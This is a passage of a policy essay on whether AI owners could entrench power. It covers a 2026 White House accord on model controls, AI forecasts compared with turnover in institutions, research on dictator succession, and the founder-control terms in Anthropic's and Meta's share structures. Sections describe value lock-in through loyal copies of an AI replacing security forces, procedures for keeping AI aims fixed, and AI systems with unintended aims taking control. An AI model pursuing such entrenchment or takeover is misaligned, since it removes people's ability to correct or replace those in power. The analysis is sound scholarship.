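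The state might also gain power over both citizens and companies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers two dangers from AI that can make all kinds of decisions as well as people can. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or companies and other private groups could become so capable that the government loses its authority. In the first case, AI owners might end up as dependent on the government as everyone else, so less reliance on human work does not by itself determine who benefits.

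### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

People already in office can act quickly when they want to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. In December, the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

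Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four kinds of control that the signatories promised for their most advanced models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and includes preventing models from hacking into other systems.
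- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also tests the controls.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Five days after the signing, Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead an AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). By mid-October it had adopted a charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

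On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December the companies must form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The accord did not need a federal election, and none took effect in the 93 days between the signing and the first deadline.

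The accord is not legally binding, creates no new regulatory requirements, and sets no fine for missing a deadline. The White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Each company also hires its own auditor.

It is too early to tell whether AI owners gained or lost from the agreement, but it may have helped them by relieving some of the pressure for a law. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility"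 for safety.

But the accord could also lead to firmer limits. It mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and both Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a start. If auditors found serious problems, legislators would have evidence they now lack, and the four controls would be easier to write into law once they had been shown to work. If an auditor's objection delayed a model's release, that would show that the accord limited the companies. If the companies cited the accord to defeat a bill and then ignored their auditors, it would have helped them more than it helped the public.

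The agreement came quickly because so few people were involved. A president and six executives could make it without waiting for Congress, and any of them could abandon it just as quickly.

### Comparing the timetables

How much the brake matters depends on whether AI advances faster than institutions replace their members. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, is among the forecasts of the fastest progress. The group's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for a forecast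 about the whole field.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports much later dates from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. These answers were unstable. The 50 per cent date was 2060 in a survey one year earlier, and 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the same researchers would probably give earlier dates now.

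Both forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but governments may take years to use those capabilities. Bullock and colleagues describe a system that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear process for following up. An AI transition could therefore take ten years even if the AI Futures Project is right about the technology.

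The table shows these forecasts alongside American turnover rates. The rate for voters is based on how many people turn 18 and how many die. The rates for Congress come from the AP's count of departures in 2026, and the rate for the court comes from the average gap between vacancies since 1971. The rates for officials come from Bolton and colleagues.

| | Turnover rate | Replaced in 2 years | Replaced in 10 years | Replaced in 25 years | Years until half are new |
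|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1.5% a year | 3% | 15% | 38% | 33 |
| House of Representatives | 25% per election | 25% | 76% | 97% | 6 |
| Senate | 19% per election | 19% | 65% | 92% | 8 |
| Supreme Court | 3.6% a year | 7% | 36% | 90% | 14 |
| Career officials | 6.2% a year | 12% | 47% | 80% | 11 |
| Career senior executives | 8% a year | 15% | 57% | 88% | 8 |
| **Chance that AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks** | | | | | |
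| AI Futures Project (2026) | | 35–65% before 2028 | Higher | Higher | |
| Grace and colleagues' survey (2023) | | 10% by 2027 | Between 10% and 50% | 50% by 2047 | |

For voters and justices, the calculation multiplies the yearly rate by the number of years, because the oldest members usually leave first and newcomers stay for decades. Replacing five of the nine justices, a majority, takes slightly longer than replacing half, about 15 years. For the other groups, it assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If a share r leaves in each period, the share replaced after n periods is

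1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Ten years contain five House elections, so if a quarter of members are replaced at each one, the share replaced over the decade is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. The figures for Congress are probably too high, because turnover in 2026 was the highest in the AP's records.

If the AI Futures Project is right and governments adopt AI as soon as it is available, turnover will hardly matter. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will sit until January 2029, and the next presidential election is in November 2028. Voters have already chosen almost all the elected officials who would respond, so any limits on AI owners would have to come from people now in office or about to enter it. Waiting for a more sympathetic cohort would delay any response until after the transition.

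In a ten-year transition, turnover would change Congress much more than the Supreme Court or the electorate. Newcomers would hold about three-quarters of the House and two-thirds of the Senate, enough to pass laws that today's members would reject. The Supreme Court would have only three or four new justices, so a majority appointed before the transition could still strike those laws down. About 85 per cent of voters would be the same people, so most of any change in public opinion would have to come from voters changing their minds.

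Over 25 years, nearly every seat and most official posts would change hands. If those offices still had power over AI owners, new officeholders could produce a response and later ones could undo it. Even so, more than 60 per cent of voters would have been adults when the transition began.

Turnover starts to affect the outcome when the transition lasts at least six to eight years, the time it takes to replace half of Congress. Turnover takes about twice as long to affect the Supreme Court, and replacing half of the electorate takes more than thirty years. In a faster transition, the outcome depends on whether people already in office change their minds, as Justice Roberts did in 1937, and on how much power AI owners gain before that happens.

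## Succession, longer lives and AI systems that do not age

Turnover also lets new holders of power undo what their predecessors did. If AI owners gained great power over the next decade, that power might eventually weaken as they retired or died. Researchers have studied succession most closely in dictatorships, where a ruler who avoids being overthrown may stay in power until death.

### What changes when a ruler dies

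A dictator's death seldom ends the dictatorship, as the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016). Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime, meaning the group in power and its rules for governing, was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When dictators left office in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent.

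Another article by the same two researchers, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, puts regime survival at 92 per cent. It also counts 79 deaths, but between 1946 and 2014, and gives no follow-up period. Survival falls over time, so this figure probably describes the immediate aftermath of a death.

Part of the contrast with other exits is unavoidable, since a coup or revolt is often what ends a regime. But the people around a dictator who dies in office also have good reason to keep the system going. They supported the ruler to the end and could lose their positions in a fight over the succession. Coups took place in 6 per cent of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32 per cent for other exits. About 22 per cent of regimes built around one person collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 per cent of those with a strong party or another established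 way of choosing a successor.

The same people can also frustrate a successor who wants reform, because a ruler's death leaves almost everyone else in the government in place. Bashar al-Assad began to release political prisoners and relax controls on the press after inheriting power in Syria in 2000, but influential figures from his father's regime blocked many of the changes.

A regime can nevertheless survive and change its policies. Jones and Olken (2003), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for signs of such changes in economic growth. Because a slump often causes a change of leader, they studied only leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to conditions in the country. Their data on 130 countries since 1945 contained 57 deaths they could use.

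Economic growth changed when autocrats died but not when democratic leaders did. After the deaths of highly autocratic leaders, annual growth rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state. After Machel died in 1986, his foreign minister, Joaquim Chissano, took over and moved towards free markets, and growth averaged 2.4 per cent. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's death in 1975 made no visible difference to growth. His son succeeded him, and Jones and Olken note that a leader's influence is hard to detect when the next leader is very similar.

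They also found that countries became somewhat more democratic on average after an autocrat died. This is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's results if most of the changes were too small to remove the ruling group.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), he points out that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

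Caplan suggests in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that a stable dictatorship attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the true believers after two generations. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, mostly fits this description. If Caplan is right, generational turnover inside the ruling party gradually weakens a regime's commitment to its founders' aims.

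Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping won power after Stalin and Mao. His book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* gives their policies much less credit for their victories than that account does. Their reforms may therefore have depended partly on who happened to win. Ryder remarked that new cohorts bring change but do not determine its direction, and the same is true of new dictators.

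Long reigns seem to make democracy less likely after a dictator leaves. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined dictators, excluding monarchs, who held power after the Cold War. When a dictator left after at least 20 years in power, democracy followed within a year in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent after shorter reigns. Repression tended to ease over the five years after a long reign, but it usually increases towards the end of one, so some of the easing may be a return to normal.

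### If rulers stopped ageing

The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. This is probably because medicine keeps dictators alive longer and they have become better at holding on to power. Nyrup links the trend to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

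Some of the economic harm may come from rulers having little time left, whatever their age. *No Country for Old Men* models a dictator who must spread the economy's resources over the rest of a reign. In the model, growth falls when the dictator expects to die or lose power sooner, and data from 116 countries support this prediction. A dictator who stopped ageing might therefore manage the economy better, but the country would lose the improvement that Jones and Olken found after an autocrat's death.

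The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. The answer was only about four years on average, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, who cited the analysis before its publication. Sandberg used databases of political leaders and a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for estimating what raises or lowers the risk of an event. In its usual form,

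h(t, a) = h₀(t) × e^(βa).

Here h is the risk that a ruler of age a loses power after t years in office, h₀(t) is the part of the risk that depends on time in office, and β measures how strongly age raises it. A new dictator faces many enemies, so the risk starts high. It falls as the dictator gets rid of rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Setting β to zero gives the expected reign of a ruler who never grows old.

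The gain is small because rivals remove most dictators long before they would die of old age. The average reign in Sandberg's data was about 12 years, so four more years would lengthen it by a third.

But an average is a poor guide to the few rulers who last longest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among dictators who had held power for at least 20 years, death was the most common exit, at 31 per cent. It accounted for half of exits among those who were also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands. Ending ageing would therefore matter most for rulers whom nobody else could remove. If 98 of every 100 ageless dictators ruled for 16 years and the other two for 1,000, those two would account for more than half of all years of dictatorship. Historical data cannot rule this out, because every ruler so far has aged.

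Sandberg's method also assumes that rivals would behave as they do now. Ambitious colleagues may wait if they expect an old ruler to die soon, but they would have less reason to wait if the ruler never aged. But AI could also make rulers harder to overthrow.

Sandberg suggests term limits as a remedy, but they are least reliable where a leader is strong enough to ignore them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research on leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get round the limit, and roughly half of those succeeded.

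### Handing a ruler's aims to AI systems

AI might remove the problem of succession even if people kept dying. Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same aims for millions of years, but leave open how likely anyone is to do so.

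The institution would first need a durable record of its founder's aims. Written instructions cannot answer questions that their author never considered. An AI system that had studied the founder's views in detail could give an opinion on new cases, and it could be copied exactly. The copies also protect against damage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies in different places, and each has an independent chance p of becoming corrupted. The chance that at least two of the three are corrupted, so that a majority vote gives the wrong answer, is

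3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. Voting cannot correct a mistake in the original system, because every copy would repeat it.

The institution would also need to carry out those aims. Rulers now depend on soldiers, police officers and officials who have aims of their own, and many coups succeed because the security forces join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did these people's jobs, no human supporters could bring the ruler down by switching sides. Rulers are also limited in how many people they can dismiss at once by a shortage of competent and loyal replacements, and AI systems could remove that limit.

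The hardest problem is keeping the systems loyal as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution store an untouched copy of the original system, start it afresh whenever a difficult decision arose, and ask whether it approved of what the more experienced systems planned to do. The institution could also give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their answers. It could reset most systems often, before they had time to change much. If some ideas still caused disagreement, a cautious institution could forbid anyone to explore them, or even halt technological progress.

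Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume it begins with uncontested military and economic power, which it could use to watch potential rivals and stop them from building dangerous weapons. Without that dominance, a foreign army could still end it, as the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years.

The philosopher William MacAskill develops this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures, so in his usage replacement slows entrenchment rather than reform. He imagines Stalin training an AI system to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have had no later generation of opportunists like the one Caplan describes.

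Rulers could also design their successors. Parents and schools now shape the young only imperfectly. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and thinks people might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to watch citizens designed to approve of the regime. Even in a democracy, the prevailing moral views could become permanent if every new mind were given them. People would still be born and die, but newcomers would hold the same views as the people they replaced.

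MacAskill describes how a government could entrench itself in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". It first secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing its risk of losing power from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 per cent but halves at each stage, the chance that it never falls is about 81 per cent.

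### Whether the aims would stay the same

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that freedom from ageing would do much to keep values from changing. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members and yet change their values greatly. Software does not age either, but people keep changing it, and it "rots" until it no longer works well. He also sees little reason to expect an AI system to store its values in a separate part that learning would not change.

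Finnveden and colleagues share this last concern. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI system's values are similar, new experience could shift them. Their answer is the checking procedure, which does not require any single system to stay the same but becomes harder to use as the world changes. A fresh copy from a century ago would need to learn a great deal before it could judge a current dispute, and that learning could shift its values too. Stopping all progress would avoid this difficulty, but few rulers would accept that while they still had foreign rivals.

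Hanson also doubts that one AI project will suddenly pull far enough ahead to take over the world. He argues that long-lived AI systems could just as easily compete with one another, as most organisms do. He warns against some of the precautions that MacAskill favours. A central authority strong enough to limit competition between countries while humanity reflects on its values could lock in the values of whoever ran it. A government powerful enough to restrain every AI owner would pose a similar risk.

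The argument's best-supported premise is that AI systems can be copied exactly, since a developer can store the numbers that determine a model's behaviour and run an identical copy years later. AI systems can also do much of the office work that governments need, but armies and police forces still consist of people. No country or company has the uncontested power that the argument requires.

The premise with the least support from current evidence is that developers can give an AI system exactly the aims they want, since attempts to shape models' values still often have only narrow effects. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would find this easier, because it could use AI systems no more capable than people, accept slow and expensive methods, and take as long as it needed. They also think that if nobody solves the problem, AI systems with unintended aims will probably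 end up in control, so failure would not restore ordinary human turnover in government. They are confident in their claims about storing values and surviving attacks, but less certain that AI systems would stay loyal.

For now, AI systems are replaced sooner than almost any human office-holder. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, usually to offer more capable ones. A model's values therefore last only if the developer chooses to train them into the next model. The people who make that choice may stay in their jobs much longer than any model stays in use.

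### Who will control AI companies next

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out unusually detailed terms for succession. The company filed the form, which American companies submit before they sell shares to the public, on 26 October. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic will have five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy only one.

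Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through one special share, which a company of theirs will hold. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, and they can do so without losing any of these votes. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

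The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they should have less to gain from putting profit before safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but leaves decisions about Claude to a small group. The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

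The founders lose control once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so at least five of the seven must leave. If each had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, it would take about 20 years for the chance that they had lost control to reach one half. A single founder with the same yearly risk would reach that point in about 14 years. A quarrel that drove several out together could end their control much sooner.

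Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance with no special focus on AI safety, so the change could alter the company's priorities. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so new trustees might resemble the old ones.

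At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg alone controls a majority of the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta has warned investors that if he still controls the company when he dies, control may pass to a person or organisation of his choice. In 2016 it proposed a plan for new shares that would also have converted his ten-vote shares into ordinary ones if he stopped leading the company, but it dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

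Control of Meta could therefore pass to a chosen heir, whereas that of Anthropic should eventually pass from its founders to the trust. An heir would not necessarily be worse. Caplan argues that hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they did not have to fight for it. But Zuckerberg, who is 42, could run Meta for another 40 years before anyone succeeded him.

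Longer lives would affect the two companies differently. If Zuckerberg stopped ageing, he might never need an heir. Anthropic's founders could still lose control by resigning or falling out, but illness and old age would no longer force them to leave. Before dying, an owner could instruct a family trust to consult an AI system trained on the owner's opinions. Human trustees would still have to cast the votes, and courts could still hold them to their legal duties, but the owner's views might guide the company for generations.

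Holders of voting shares decide who runs a company, but legislators can still tax it, regulate it or change the law on voting shares. Some companies already set a date on which their founders' extra votes expire. A fixed date would work even if founders stopped ageing, whereas a rule that ends those votes at death or retirement might never take effect.
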